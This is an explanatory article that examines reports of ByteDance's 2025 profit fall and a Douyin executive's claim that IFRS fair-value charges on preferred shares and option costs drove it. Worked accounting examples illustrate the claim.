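# ByteDance's 2025 profit drop and Li Liang's accounting explanation

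## What did Li Liang say, and what was he answering?

ByteDance is a Beijing-based technology company that owns the short-video app TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Zhang Yiming founded it in 2012 and Liang Rubo is its chief executive, according to a company profile by The Information, an American technology news site. Li Liang is a vice-president of Douyin Group, the ByteDance arm that runs Douyin. ByteDance is privately held and publishes no accounts, so nearly everything outsiders know about its profit comes from people who have seen the figures and speak to reporters anonymously.

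In April 2026, several Chinese news outlets reported that ByteDance's net profit had fallen by more than 70% in 2025 because of its spending on artificial intelligence. Li Liang replied on social media. He did not dispute the figure, but said that it followed international accounting rules and included changes in the cost of preferred shares and share options. Without those changes, he said, revenue and profit had both grown. If he is right, ByteDance's business had a decent year and the reported drop was largely due to accounting. Otherwise, AI spending may have consumed most of the profit of one of China's largest companies.

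### The reports of 20 April 2026

The story broke on Monday. CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026) credits the figures to Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper. Net profit (what is left of revenue after all costs, gains, losses and tax) fell more than 70% from 2024. ByteDance had sharply raised its AI spending in the third and fourth quarters, which reduced its net profit margin (net profit as a share of revenue). Revenue still grew by roughly 20% in China and nearly 50% abroad, raising the overseas share of revenue from 25% to over 30%. Much of the overseas growth came from TikTok Shop, the app's shopping service, where the value of goods sold rose by nearly 70%.

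The revenue figures roughly fit together. If 2024 revenue was 100, with 25 from overseas, then growth of 50% abroad and 20% at home gives 37.5 and 90, or 127.5 in total, with an overseas share of 29%. That is close enough to "over 30%" for numbers this rounded, and it implies that total revenue rose by about 27%. If net profit fell by 70% in the same year, each yuan of revenue produced less than a quarter of the net profit it did in 2024. A drop this large needs an explanation, especially when revenue is growing so fast.

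News reports attributed the profit drop to AI spending. Yang's report for the Chinese news site Jiemian, *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*, cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed heavy second-half spending on AI chips, model development and computing infrastructure. A source in Lv's (2026) article for the financial outlet Yicai, *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment*, gave much the same explanation. By that evening, the American outlet Semafor had repeated it for readers abroad in *ByteDance profit falls on AI spending* (2026).

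Neither Yang's source nor Lv's, as reported, mentioned preferred shares or options. CnTechPost came closest, describing a virtual-share plan that ByteDance piloted in late 2025 for its Doubao AI business, but it treats the plan as a way to keep talented staff and does not connect it with the fall in profit.

### Who reported it first, and from whom?

It is unclear which outlet reported the story first. CnTechPost credits Securities Times alone. Index.vn, a Vietnamese site whose article draws on the South China Morning Post, credits both Securities Times and the technology outlet 36Kr, and says they relied on sources familiar with the matter. The order of publication probably matters less than how many people were behind the story, which may be very few. Lv cites one source, Yang cites one person, and TechNode, relaying Jiemian's Chinese report, refers only to "sources". The outlets also give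 the same few rounded figures, including the rise in the overseas share from 25% to 30%. Those figures could all have come from one person or document, so the outlets' agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, gave a different origin for the numbers. Its article *ByteDance‘s Profit Plunges 70% on Aggressive AI Spending* (2026) states that ByteDance "disclosed the operational data for 2025 on Monday". The same article attributes the overseas share of revenue to sources with knowledge of the matter, which is an odd way to report something a company has just made public. Other outlets contradict the claim of a public release. Lv writes that ByteDance had not officially confirmed the figures. Yang says the company did not respond to a request for comment, and TechNode also records no comment. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, introduces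 the AI explanation with "It has been reported", which is not how one would cite a company announcement.

These accounts can be reconciled if an update to shareholders leaked on or just before 20 April, though this is a guess. Caixin could loosely call such a leak a disclosure, while everyone else cited unnamed sources. Private companies report to their investors even when they tell the public nothing, and Yang reports that ByteDance has told its shareholders to expect still more technology investment in 2026, along with extra compliance costs overseas. The 70% figure would then be a real number from ByteDance's books that reached the press without the explanatory notes that normally accompany financial statements.

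The reported fall is still uncertain, because other leaks suggest that profit rose in 2025. Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) put net income at about $40 billion for the first three quarters alone. The Information later reported a 27% rise in full-year net profit, according to Dong's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*. A 27% rise and a 70% fall cannot both describe the same measure of profit, so either some of the sources were wrong or the sources used "net profit" to mean different things. Li's reply concerns the second possibility.

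### Li's reply

Li had answered by the evening of 21 April. He made several separate claims in his post, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives a fairly full account of it in English.

Li first said that the 70% figure was calculated under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a set of accounting rules that companies in much of the world follow. Most American companies use a different set, US GAAP. The choice can matter a great deal here because it helps determine whether a rise in the value of a company's own shares can show up as a loss.

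Li then accepted part of the press reports, saying the figure did reflect rising investment in "emerging businesses". In The Standard's account, he does not single out AI, and the phrase could cover other young businesses too.

His main addition was that the figure also reflected changes in preferred-share and option-related costs. Preferred shares give investors rights that ordinary shares lack, such as the right to redeem them (hand them back for money) or convert them into ordinary shares. IFRS requires a company to record some preferred shares as debt. The company may then have to restate that debt at fair value, the estimated price at which it would change hands on a given date. When the fair value rises, the company books a loss, called a fair-value charge here, although it pays out no cash. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price set in advance. Technology companies pay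 staff partly in options and similar awards, and "option costs" are the expense they book for doing so.

Li then said that, without the changes in these two items, overall revenue and profit had kept growing. This is his most important claim, and the part to test is profit, since neither item affects revenue. He was saying that ByteDance's adjusted profit, which excludes items a company considers unrepresentative of its business, rose in 2025. He did not say by how much, or whether he had started from net profit or from operating profit, which is the profit from running the business before financing items and tax.

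Finally, he conceded that the operating profit margin had declined in the second half of 2025, though less steeply than reported. He attributed the decline to investment in new businesses and slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce. The reports that blamed AI do not mention the e-commerce slowdown. It is unflattering to Li's own division, so his citing it is a modest reason to believe him.

The phrase "less steeply than reported" compares two different measures. The press reports described a fall in the *net* profit margin, and Li answered with the *operating* profit margin. Both statements can be true, because a fair-value charge on preferred shares usually sits outside operating profit, so a large one could sharply reduce the net margin and barely change the operating margin. Option costs normally count against operating profit, because staff pay is part of the cost of running the business.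 So if Li meant the operating margin under IFRS, and it fell only a little, option costs cannot explain most of the fall in the net margin, and the preferred shares become the most likely cause. But he may have excluded option costs before calculating the margin, in which case this conclusion does not follow.

Operating profit can also rise while the margin falls, so Li's claims are consistent with one another on this point. For example, if a company's revenue grows from 100 to 127.5 and its operating margin drops from 25% to 20%, its operating profit rises from 25 to 25.5.

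### "Not only" or "mainly"?

The English versions of Li's post differ on how much of the fall he attributed to accounting. In The Standard, he says that the figure represents "not only" rising investment "but also" the changes in preferred-share and option costs, without saying how much each contributed.

Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) reports a stronger claim from Li, that the drop stemmed "mainly" from preferred-share and option costs and that these did not reflect actual operations. "Mainly" means that more than half of the fall came from these items. This explanation differs from Caixin's own headline, which attributes the plunge to aggressive AI spending.

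Index.vn has a third version, in which Li mentions employee option costs but not preferred shares, and says that the profit figure "does not fully reflect the core operating performance". The omission changes his argument, because options are a form of pay, and asking people to ignore staff pay is a bigger request than asking them to ignore a revaluation of the company's own shares. This version deserves the least weight because it is at least second-hand and both of the others include preferred shares.

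The Standard and Caixin both report Li as saying that profit excluding the two items grew. That claim is stronger than either "not only" or "mainly", although the choice between those wordings seems to decide whether AI spending was the principal cause of the fall or a secondary one. An invented example shows why. Suppose net profit was 100 in 2024, after 20 of preferred-share and option costs, so profit without those costs was 120. In 2025 net profit falls to 30, while profit without those costs grows to 125. The costs must then have risen from 20 to 95, and that increase of 75 is more than the entire fall of 70 in net profit.

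Whatever the starting numbers, if profit rises without certain costs but falls with them, those costs must have increased by more than profit fell. So if Li's growth claim is true of net profit, preferred-share and option costs account for more than the whole drop. AI spending would still have reduced profit, perhaps by a lot, but it would not have turned a rise into a fall. On that reading, Caixin's "mainly" is weaker than Li's position, and The Standard's "not only" is weaker still.

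The argument depends on what Li meant by "profit". If he meant operating profit when he said that it grew, the argument fails, because operating profit excludes financing items, tax and most fair-value charges. Another of these items could then have contributed to the fall in net profit. We cannot tell which kind of profit he meant from the wording of a translated social-media post.

### How much weight can the post bear?

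Li gave no amounts in any of these versions. Listed companies that publish an adjusted profit normally also publish a reconciliation, a table that starts from the official profit and adds back each excluded item to reach the adjusted figure. Readers can then see how large each item is and judge whether it should be excluded. Li's post has no reconciliation, so nobody outside the company can check his explanation. The preferred-share and option costs for 2024 and 2025 would have provided most of the information needed to check it.

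He is also an executive of one ByteDance division, speaking on social media about the whole group's accounts. That does not make him uninformed, and his willingness to explain the 70% figure instead of denying it is probably the best public evidence that the figure is genuine. ByteDance has shown it will deny a number it considers wrong. Yang (2026), in *抖音李亮：腾讯短剧、短视频增长速度远超抖音和红果*, reported for the news site DoNews that estimates circulating in October 2026 put the yearly revenue of ByteDance's short-drama app Hongguo at 40 billion yuan or more. Hongguo's official account called the figures untrue. Li separately complained about false information on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and disputed a scholar's description of ByteDance's dominance.

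ByteDance does not seem to approve every word of Li's posts before he publishes them. On 5 November 2026 he wrote that the company had criticised him for the heated language of his recent remarks, according to Caijing's *抖音李亮：言辞激烈被公司批评，期待短剧出海超越好莱坞* (2026). He wrote this more than six months after the profit dispute, and the criticism concerned his tone, not his accuracy.

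## How can a company's own preferred shares reduce its profit?

Li's explanation relies on an accounting result that sounds backwards: when investors decide that a company is worth more, the company may have to report a loss. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes IFRS, has spread the relevant rules over several standards. IAS 32 covers whether a share is a debt at all. IFRS 9 covers how to carry that debt and where to book changes in its value, and IFRS 13 covers how to estimate the value. ("IAS" is simply the label on older standards that remain part of IFRS.)

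### When does a share count as a debt?

A balance sheet divides the claims on a company's assets into liabilities, which the company has to settle, and equity, which is what remains for the owners. Ordinary shares are normally equity, but preferred shares can be either. The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 32 Financial Instruments* requires a company to classify preferred shares when it issues them, based on what the contract obliges it to do rather than on the shares' legal name.

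Companies most often treat a preferred share as a liability because they may have to redeem it, meaning buy it back, either on a set date or when the investor demands it. Even if the investor never makes that demand, the share is a liability because the company has no unconditional right to refuse. This is true whether or not the company could afford to pay. If only the company can choose to redeem the share, it has no obligation to do so until it makes that choice. A share is usually equity if nobody can force the company to redeem it and dividends are at the company's discretion.

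Start-up investors often hold a conditional version of this right. For instance, they might be able to ask for their money back if the company has not listed on a stock exchange by an agreed date. The company usually still has to record a liability in such cases. It must do so if payment depends on an uncertain event that neither side controls, unless the condition is not genuine or applies only when the company is wound up.

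A share can also be a liability because of how it converts. If an investor can swap each preferred share for exactly one ordinary share, the investor gains and loses along with the other owners. But if the company has promised as many ordinary shares as are worth $100, the investor gets $100 of value whatever the share price, so the company is in effect paying a debt with its own shares. Under IAS 32, an obligation to deliver a *variable* number of shares is therefore a liability.

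Start-up contracts are rarely as clear-cut as the $100 case. A more typical clause protects investors from dilution by giving them extra ordinary shares if the company later sells shares at a lower price. That can be enough to make the number of shares variable. The IASB's interpretations committee noted in 2014, when considering another kind of convertible instrument, that the definition sets no minimum degree of variability.

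A company does not change how it classifies a convertible instrument just because conversion has become more likely. Early investors in a start-up whose shares are now worth fifty times what they paid would be foolish to ask for their original money back, but the company may still have to carry those shares as a liability.

A company never records changes in the fair value of its own equity, but it includes gains and losses on a liability in profit, even if the holder's claim amounts to a share of whatever is left after the company pays everyone else. If two investors each owned 1% of a company and made identical gains on paper, only the gains of the one holding redeemable preferred shares would affect the company's reported profit.

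### How a higher valuation becomes a loss

Companies carry most loans at amortised cost, which is roughly the amount borrowed plus accrued interest, less repayments. An increase in the borrower's value does not raise that figure. Unlike an ordinary loan, a convertible preferred share includes a right to convert, which becomes more valuable as the company does. Accountants call such a feature an embedded derivative.

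The IASB's *International Financial Reporting Standard 9 Financial Instruments* usually lets the company either separate the conversion right, carry it at fair value and treat the remainder as ordinary debt, or carry the whole instrument at fair value. If the company has to separate the conversion right but cannot measure it, it must carry the whole instrument at fair value. A company that opts for fair value does so when it issues the shares and cannot later change the method to avoid the charges.

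This choice makes only a limited difference in a fast-growing company, because both methods measure the conversion right at fair value and most of the increase in value comes from that right. Classifying the conversion right as equity would make a large difference, and this can happen when investors convert into a fixed number of shares. IAS 32 then requires the company to split the instrument into a debt part and an equity part at the outset, and the company never revalues the equity part. ByteDance has booked tens of billions of dollars of losses on its convertible securities, so probably either its conversion terms fail the fixed-number test or its redemption price rises with the value of the company.

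Once a company measures the liability at fair value, an increase in that value is a loss and a decrease is a gain, and both are normally included in profit for the year they occur. Companies that report under US GAAP usually do not record this charge on their preferred shares.

Treating the increase as a loss makes some sense from the ordinary shareholders' side. If the preferred investors' claim grows from $500m to $650m, any given pool of assets leaves $150m less for everyone else. But the claim normally grows because the business has become more valuable. The company has to record the larger claim, while its balance sheet leaves out most of the added value, such as the value of a brand or an audience it built itself. People disagree about whether readers of the accounts should therefore ignore the charge.

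There is one exception, for changes in the company's own credit risk. The fair value of a debt depends partly on the chance that the borrower will fail to pay. If a company gets into trouble, investors will pay less for its debt, so without this exception the company would report a profit from becoming less creditworthy. Under IFRS 9, a company that has opted for fair value books this part of the change in "other comprehensive income", a category for gains and losses that stay out of profit, and books the rest in profit. It books the whole change in profit only if splitting it would create or enlarge an accounting mismatch, meaning that gains and losses that should offset each other would be reported in different places.

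The exception probably removes little of the charge at a thriving start-up, because the value of its convertible preferred shares depends much more on what the business is worth than on the risk of default. If the shares rose in value by $150m, and $5m of that came from the company becoming a safer borrower, the company would still book $145m against profit.

### What is an unlisted share worth?

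A private company's preferred shares have no stock-market price, so the company has to estimate their value. IFRS 13, the IASB standard on fair value, requires an estimate of what it would cost to transfer the liability to someone else on the balance-sheet date. Because hardly anyone buys such liabilities, the company estimates what an investor would pay to own the preferred shares.

The company has to value the shares using the best evidence it can get. A quoted price for the identical share in an active market (Level 1) takes priority, followed by other observable prices, such as occasional trades in the same share (Level 2). Level 3 covers inputs that nobody can observe, such as the company's own forecasts. A valuation is classified at the level of its lowest-ranked significant input, so valuations of start-up shares tend to end up in Level 3.

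The price in the last funding round is a natural starting point for the valuation. If that price was fair and the company plans to use a model afterwards, it must calibrate the model to reproduce the price investors paid. At later reporting dates it updates the inputs, perhaps because its forecasts have improved or because listed competitors have lost value. It should apply its method consistently, but it may change the method if the new result is at least as representative of fair value. Honest accountants could reach quite different valuations from the same facts, and a modest difference in valuation can make a large difference to profit.

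ByteDance's valuation has changed a great deal. *TikTok owner ByteDance's annual revenue jumps to $34.3 Billion*, a Wall Street Journal report by Lin, gave a figure of $180bn for a funding round in late 2020. By June 2021, recent trades valued the company at about $300bn (Reuters, 2021). A share buyback in October 2022 still implied $300bn, according to ETCentric's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Sees Losses Rise but Shows Profit* (2022). A later offer to buy back shares from staff at $160 each implied $223bn, and The Information noted that outside investors appeared to be trading shares among themselves for even less.

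If ByteDance's accountants had followed the buyback valuations down from $300bn to $223bn, a fall of about 26%, the company would have booked a large gain on its preferred shares. We do not know whether they did. These valuations also multiply one share price by the total number of shares, as if every share had the same rights. A preferred share with a right to redemption should be worth at least as much as the ordinary share it converts into. So nobody can work out ByteDance's liability just by taking a percentage of a reported valuation.

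### An example

An invented company has 50 million preferred shares, which it carries as a liability at fair value. It makes an operating profit of $200m every year and has no interest or other financing costs. The preferred shares are worth $10 each at the start of the first year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Value of one preferred share at year end | $10 | $13 | $10 |
| Preferred-share liability | $500m | $650m | $500m |
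| Operating profit | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| Fair-value charge (−) or gain (+) | $0 | −$150m | +$150m |
| Pre-tax profit | $200m | $50m | $350m |

In the second year, each preferred share gains $3, which adds $150m to the liability. The company books that increase as a charge, which cuts its pre-tax profit by 75%, from $200m to $50m. The charge involves no cash, so the company has as much money in the bank as if the share price had stayed at $10.

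Then investors change their minds and the price returns to $10. The company books a gain of $150m, and pre-tax profit is seven times what it was the year before. The business earned $200m from its operations each year, but someone who read only the last line of the table would think that it had collapsed and then recovered spectacularly. The reported recovery came from investors becoming less optimistic about the company. Over the three years the charge and the gain cancel out.

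Tax can make net profit fall even more steeply. Suppose the tax rate is 20% and the charge is not tax-deductible. The company then pays $40m of tax in each of the first two years, and its net profit falls 94%, from $160m to $10m.

The effect also depends heavily on the size of the liability relative to profit. In the example, the liability starts at 2.5 times annual operating profit. Investors often value technology companies at far higher multiples. If a company is worth 25 times its operating profit and preferred shares make up half of that value, the liability is 12.5 times operating profit. An 8% rise in the value of the preferred shares would then wipe out a year's operating profit.

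A rise in the value of preferred shares reduces that year's profit, but does not necessarily make it lower than the previous year's. Suppose that in the third year the preferred shares rise again, from $13 to $16. The company books another charge of $150m, and its pre-tax profit is $50m for the second year running. For preferred shares to explain ByteDance's drop in profit between 2024 and 2025, its charge must have been much larger in 2025, or a gain in 2024 must have been followed by a charge in 2025.

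### What happens when the company lists?

The charges normally end when the company lists on the stock market, because start-ups' preferred shares usually convert into ordinary shares at that point. The company revalues the preferred shares at the conversion date, which produces one last charge or gain, then removes the liability and records the same amount as equity. Under the IASB's IAS 32, a convertible instrument that converts at maturity produces no gain or loss. The same is true of conversion at a listing when the shares are already carried at an up-to-date fair value.

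Suppose the invented company lists during its third year, when its preferred shares are worth $15 instead of $10. It books a final charge of $2 a share, or $100m, and moves $750m from liabilities to equity. Its share price could double the next day without affecting its profit, because companies do not record changes in the value of their own equity.

The accounts of Kuaishou, a Chinese rival of Douyin that listed in Hong Kong in February 2021, fit this pattern. In its *Annual Report 2020*, Kuaishou calculated its adjusted result by adding back staff share awards and fair-value changes on convertible redeemable preferred shares. Its *Annual Report 2021* still included the preferred-share item, as one would expect for a year that began before the listing. The definition in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still includes staff share awards but no longer includes the preferred-share item.

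Listing restores the equity that the earlier losses removed, but those losses stay in the company's record. Pandaily's *ByteDance Did Not Lose $84.9B in 2021 as Claimed* gives an example from the Chinese outlet LatePost, in which investors buy in when a company is worth $10bn, its value rises to $50bn, and the company records a "loss" of $40bn that "will be offset after listing". The offset happens on the balance sheet, where the liability disappears and equity rises by the same amount, without the company reporting a $40bn profit.

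LatePost's example also overstates the charge unless the investors own the whole company, because only the preferred shares produce a charge. If those shares made up 40% of the company and rose in value at the same rate, the loss would be $16bn.

ByteDance has never listed. It shelved plans for an offshore listing after government officials told it to focus on data-security risks, according to *TikTok parent ByteDance sees losses swell in push for growth*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Fox Business. The charges can continue as long as its preferred shares remain outstanding on the same terms. Li mentioned the charges in April 2026, which suggests they have continued.

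### ByteDance's accounts from 2020 to early 2022

ByteDance's earlier results show the size of the effect and are much better documented than those for 2025. The 2020 figures come from a memo to employees. A ByteDance spokesperson confirmed them by email, according to Bloomberg News' *TikTok owner ByteDance reports $2.1bn loss after share issue* (2021).

The figures for 2021 and early 2022 come from a financial report that ByteDance sent to employees in August 2022 and that the Wall Street Journal obtained. According to ETCentric, it contained more than 100 pages of disclosures for staff in the company's share programme. ByteDance declined to comment on the report, but Pandaily reports that people close to the company confirmed the data to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet.

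| $bn | 2020 | 2021 | First quarter 2021 | First quarter 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 34.3 | 61.7 | about 11.9 (implied) | 18.3 |
| Operating profit or loss | −2.1 | −7.15 | not reported | profit, amount not reported |
| Loss from value changes on convertible securities | about 43 (implied) | 75.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Net loss | 45 | 84.9 | 29.1 | 4.7 |

ByteDance reported a net loss of $84.9bn on revenue of $61.7bn, but its operating loss was $7.15bn. Changes in the value of its own securities added $75.6bn, nearly nine-tenths of the net loss. Tax and other items made up the remaining $2bn or so.

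ByteDance's 2021 operating loss was far too small to include the charge on its preferred shares, so the company must have recorded the charge outside operating profit, as is usual. If it still did so in 2025, preferred shares cannot explain the decline in operating margin that Li conceded.

It is unclear exactly which securities were involved. Lin attributed the 2020 net loss largely to a rise in the fair value of "convertible redeemable preferred shares". The 2022 story refers more vaguely to "a range of convertible securities", and Pandaily calls them convertible bonds. Preferred shares probably still accounted for most of the 2021 amount, since the charges for the two years are of the same order of magnitude and ByteDance had raised billions of dollars by selling shares to investors. But some of the $75.6bn could relate to other instruments.

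The sources also contradict each other about 2020. Fox Business reports that the value changes rose by more than 76% in 2021, while Pandaily reports that they fell by more than 76%. If they rose by 76% to $75.6bn, the 2020 figure was about $43bn. Adding that year's operating loss of $2.1bn gives $45bn, which matches the reported net loss almost exactly. If they fell by 76% to $75.6bn, the 2020 figure would have been $315bn, which is seven times that year's net loss and well above the $180bn at which investors valued the entire company in late 2020. Pandaily, or the report it drew on, must have reversed the direction.

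Reuters cited a person who said that the wider net loss in 2020 was "partly" due to the preferred shares. Based on the $43bn figure, they accounted for roughly 95% of the net loss, so Lin's "largely" is more accurate.

The 2021 charge is consistent with the prices investors were paying if preferred shares made up about three-fifths of ByteDance. The company's valuation rose by about $120bn between the funding round of late 2020 and the trades that Reuters reported in June 2021, and the charge equals 63% of that increase. Three-fifths is a believable share for a business that outside investors had financed so heavily. This is only a rough check, because the dates do not match the accounting year and the price in a trade between investors may differ from an accountant's estimate.

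ByteDance booked a loss because the preferred shares it had issued rose in value. Journalists found this confusing at the time. Fox Business explains an unrealised loss from the investor's side, as a drop in a security's value before its owner sells it.

Higher revenue and cost cuts cannot fully explain why ByteDance's net loss shrank to $4.7bn in the first quarter of 2022, from $29.1bn a year earlier, although ETCentric attributed the change to "a new fiscal austerity". Higher revenue could explain at most $6.4bn of the $24.4bn improvement. Cost cuts would have had to supply the other $18bn, which is more than the roughly $17bn that ByteDance spent on operating costs in an average quarter of 2021.

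A smaller fair-value charge is the obvious explanation, and Fox Business raises the possibility that ByteDance had adjusted its valuation after the Chinese government's crackdown on technology companies. The adjustment was not necessarily a cut. ByteDance reported a net loss that quarter despite making an operating profit, so it may well have booked another charge on its convertible securities, though a far smaller one than the year before.

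## How do employee share options enter profit?

The other item in Li's explanation was option costs. A company that gives staff options instead of cash still receives their work, so it has to value the options and record an expense. The rules are in IFRS 2, which is separate from the standards that cover preferred shares.

ByteDance also gives staff restricted share units, which are promises of a share to an employee who stays long enough. IFRS 2 covers these too.

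### Settled in shares or settled in cash

The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 2 Share-based Payment* (2004) sets different rules for awards settled in a company's own shares and awards settled in cash. For an award settled in shares, the company estimates the fair value at the grant date, when it and the employee agree on the terms, and does not revise that value later, even if the share price changes. It spreads the expense over the vesting period, the time an employee must work to earn the award.

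An award settled in cash is a liability. The company revalues the liability at every reporting date until it pays, and includes the change in value in profit or loss. The total expense ends up equal to the cash paid.

Suppose a company grants 1m options that are worth $20 each at grant and all vest after four years, and that nobody leaves before then. If the company settles in shares, the total cost is 1m × $20 = $20m, or $5m a year. If it settles in cash, it must calculate at the end of each year how much it owes for the work employees have done so far.

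| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Value of one option at year end | $20 | $30 | $50 |
| Part of the four years completed | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| Liability if settled in cash | 1m × $20 × 1/4 = $5m | 1m × $30 × 2/4 = $15m | 1m × $50 × 3/4 = $37.5m |
| Expense if settled in cash | $5m | $15m − $5m = $10m | $37.5m − $15m = $22.5m |
| Expense if settled in shares | $5m | $5m | $5m |

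The third-year expense of $22.5m includes $12.5m for that year's service at the new value of $50, and $10m because the half of the award that staff had already earned is now worth $20 more per option. If the value stays at $50, the fourth year costs another $12.5m and the total comes to $50m, compared with $20m for the same award settled in shares. If the value drops back to $20 in the fourth year, the liability falls from $37.5m to $20m and the company books a gain of $17.5m.

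Some employees leave before their awards vest. Under either treatment, the company counts only the awards it expects to vest and revises that estimate over time. If it settles in shares and learns in the second year that a fifth of the options will lapse, the total expense to date should be $8m (800,000 × $20 × 2/4). It booked $5m in the first year, so it books $3m in the second.

Most awards also vest in instalments, and companies applying IFRS 2 normally treat each instalment as a separate award with its own vesting period, which brings the expense forward. Feng's *TikTok owner ByteDance allows employees to cash in stock options earlier* describes the schedule ByteDance adopted in January 2024. Staff receive 20% of an award after one year, 25% after the second, 25% after the third and the rest after the fourth. The first year's expense therefore includes all of the first instalment, half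 of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, or about 48% of the award. On a $20m award settled in shares, that is $9.7m, instead of the $5m from spreading the expense evenly over four years. ByteDance also moved to quarterly vesting after the first year, which would push the figure a little higher. A large grant early in 2025 could therefore have cost ByteDance a good deal that year, while one made in December would have cost very little.

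### Do ByteDance's buybacks count as settling in cash?

Feng reported that ByteDance staff could turn their shares into cash only by selling them to the company, which had held buybacks twice a year since 2017. An employee who works for four years, receives shares and sells them straight back has in effect been paid in cash. This raises the question of which accounting treatment applies.

Under IFRS 2, an award is clearly cash-settled if the employee can make the company buy the shares, or if the company must buy them when the employee leaves. An award that lets the company choose between paying cash and giving shares is also clearly cash-settled if the company has a past practice or stated policy of paying cash.

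ByteDance's plan may not fit either description. If staff receive real shares and can then accept or ignore a buyback offer, ByteDance could argue that it settled the award when it delivered the shares. The later purchase would be a transaction with a shareholder, so the company would deduct the price from equity and count only the amount paid above fair value as an expense. In the example, if the company bought back all the options for $50 each at the end of year four, it would pay $50m under either treatment. But it would record only $20m of expense over the four years if it treated the options as settled in shares.

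The accounting firm network Grant Thornton discusses a similar case in *Cash-settled share-based payment arrangements with employees*. An unlisted company does not have to buy back shares from departing staff, but so far it has always chosen to. Grant Thornton accepts more than one treatment. The company may classify the awards as cash-settled if its record has given staff a valid expectation of cash. If it offers the same buyback to all shareholders, it may instead ignore the buyback and treat the awards as settled in shares.

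ByteDance's eight years of regular buybacks are decent evidence for the cash treatment, especially when staff have no other buyer. But the treatment also depends on the plan's terms, and ByteDance has not published those or how it accounts for the options.

TikTok Germany disclosed in its 2024 accounts (*Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2024 bis zum 31.12.2024*, 2025) that its parent, ByteDance Ltd., grants restricted share units and offers to buy them back individually. TikTok Germany booked no provision for them, but it follows German accounting rules, so this does not show how the group treats the awards. A subsidiary's IFRS accounts might not show it either, because under IFRS 2 a subsidiary that has no obligation to settle an award treats it as settled in shares, even if its parent will pay staff in cash.

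### What could have raised the cost in 2025?

ByteDance may have granted staff more options. TechNode's *ByteDance accelerates vesting schedule to quarterly for staff* (2024) reported that from 2025, annual incentives would combine performance options with a bonus capped at three months' salary. If the cap led ByteDance to reward its best performers with options instead of cash, option costs would rise even if total pay did not.

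ByteDance also made special grants to technical staff in Seed, its AI research division. According to Deep News' *ByteDance's Seed Division Issues Million-Level Stock Options* (September 2025), employees could receive 90,000, 110,000 or 130,000 options a month for about 18 months. These figures are probably amounts in yuan rather than numbers of options. At the $160 a share that ByteDance offered staff in November 2023, 90,000 shares would be worth $14.4m, which is implausibly large for one employee's monthly grant. In yuan, each person's total would be about 1.6m to 2.3m, which fits the headline's "million-level". If a thousand people received 2m yuan each, the programme would cost roughly $290m, with only part of that falling in 2025. That is small compared with ByteDance's reported profits, which run to tens of billions of dollars.

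A higher share value can raise the cost even if the number of awards doesn't increase. If ByteDance granted the same number of restricted share units as in 2024 and each was worth 30% more, the new grants would cost 30% more. This applies only if ByteDance sets awards as a number of units. If it promises an employee $100,000 of shares, the employee gets fewer shares when the price is higher. Under the share-settled treatment, a higher price does not affect the cost of awards from earlier years.

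Revaluation could have had a much larger effect, but only if ByteDance treats its awards as cash-settled. It would then have to revalue every unpaid award, including those that vested years ago. Staff have already done the work for vested awards, so the company could not spread the increase in their value over future years. If employees held 20m vested awards and each rose by $50, the company would immediately book an extra $1bn of expense. Of the possible causes, this is probably the most capable of producing a sudden jump in expense in a year when the share value rose sharply.

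ByteDance could also have changed the terms of existing awards. Under IFRS 2, a company that makes an award more valuable, for example by cutting the price staff pay to exercise an option, must expense the increase in value. If the company cancels an award before it vests, it must normally book the remaining cost at once.

Removing a performance condition can have a bigger effect. While a company expects staff to miss a condition such as a profit target, it books no expense for the awards that depend on it. If it later drops the condition, it has to book the expense for all the service to date at once. In the share-settled example, a company that had booked nothing for two years would book $15m in the third.

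ByteDance has dropped a condition like this before. Reuters' *TikTok parent ByteDance to allow US staff to cash out shares* reported in July 2023 that restricted shares held by US employees would vest with time alone. Previously, vesting had also required a "liquidity event" such as a stock-market listing or a sale of the company. Any catch-up expense from that decision probably fell in 2023. But at the end of 2024, TikTok Germany still described an unspecified performance condition on its staff's awards, which it considered unlikely to be met. If ByteDance relaxed that condition in 2025, the group might have booked several years of expense at once, but none of the reports on its 2025 pay policies mentions such a change.

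### The December 2025 pay memo

*ByteDance Lifts 2025 Bonus Pool by 35%* (Lv, 2025) reported on 19 December 2025 that ByteDance had emailed staff worldwide about changes to pay. The company was increasing total annual bonus spending for 2025, including performance options, by 35% and spending on salary adjustments by 150%. It was also raising the upper and lower limits on total pay at every job level.

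Storyboard18's *TikTok plans bigger pay hikes and cash bonuses for top performers*, citing Business Insider, reported a rise of around 50% in overall spending on rewards. The two reports are compatible if the 50% covers both bonuses and pay rises, and if ByteDance had previously spent about 15% as much on pay rises as on bonuses.

Only part of this could have affected 2025 profit. The bonus pool rewards performance in 2025, so ByteDance should have booked the cash bonuses that year even if it paid them in 2026. But cash bonuses are not option costs, so they do not support Li's explanation. The timing of the expense for the performance options depends on when the vesting period starts. If staff were already earning the options in 2025, some of the expense belongs in that year. If vesting began with a grant in early 2026, the expense starts then. Pay rises announced in late December would mostly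 affect 2026, and they are not option costs either.

The memo shows that ByteDance was becoming more generous, but it is weak evidence of a large rise in option costs in 2025 because Lv did not report how much of the bonus pool consisted of options.

### The separate Doubao options

In late 2025, ByteDance piloted a virtual-share plan for its Doubao AI business, separate from its ordinary options. GMT8 Press reported on 4 November 2025, in *Byte implements the "Bean Bag Stock" incentive plan*, that staff in the pilot would receive the shares at a very favourable price, with a repurchase mechanism like the one for ByteDance options. ("Bean Bag" is a literal translation of Doubao.) The initial valuation reflected only what ByteDance had put into the business, and the company planned to revalue the shares as the business developed.

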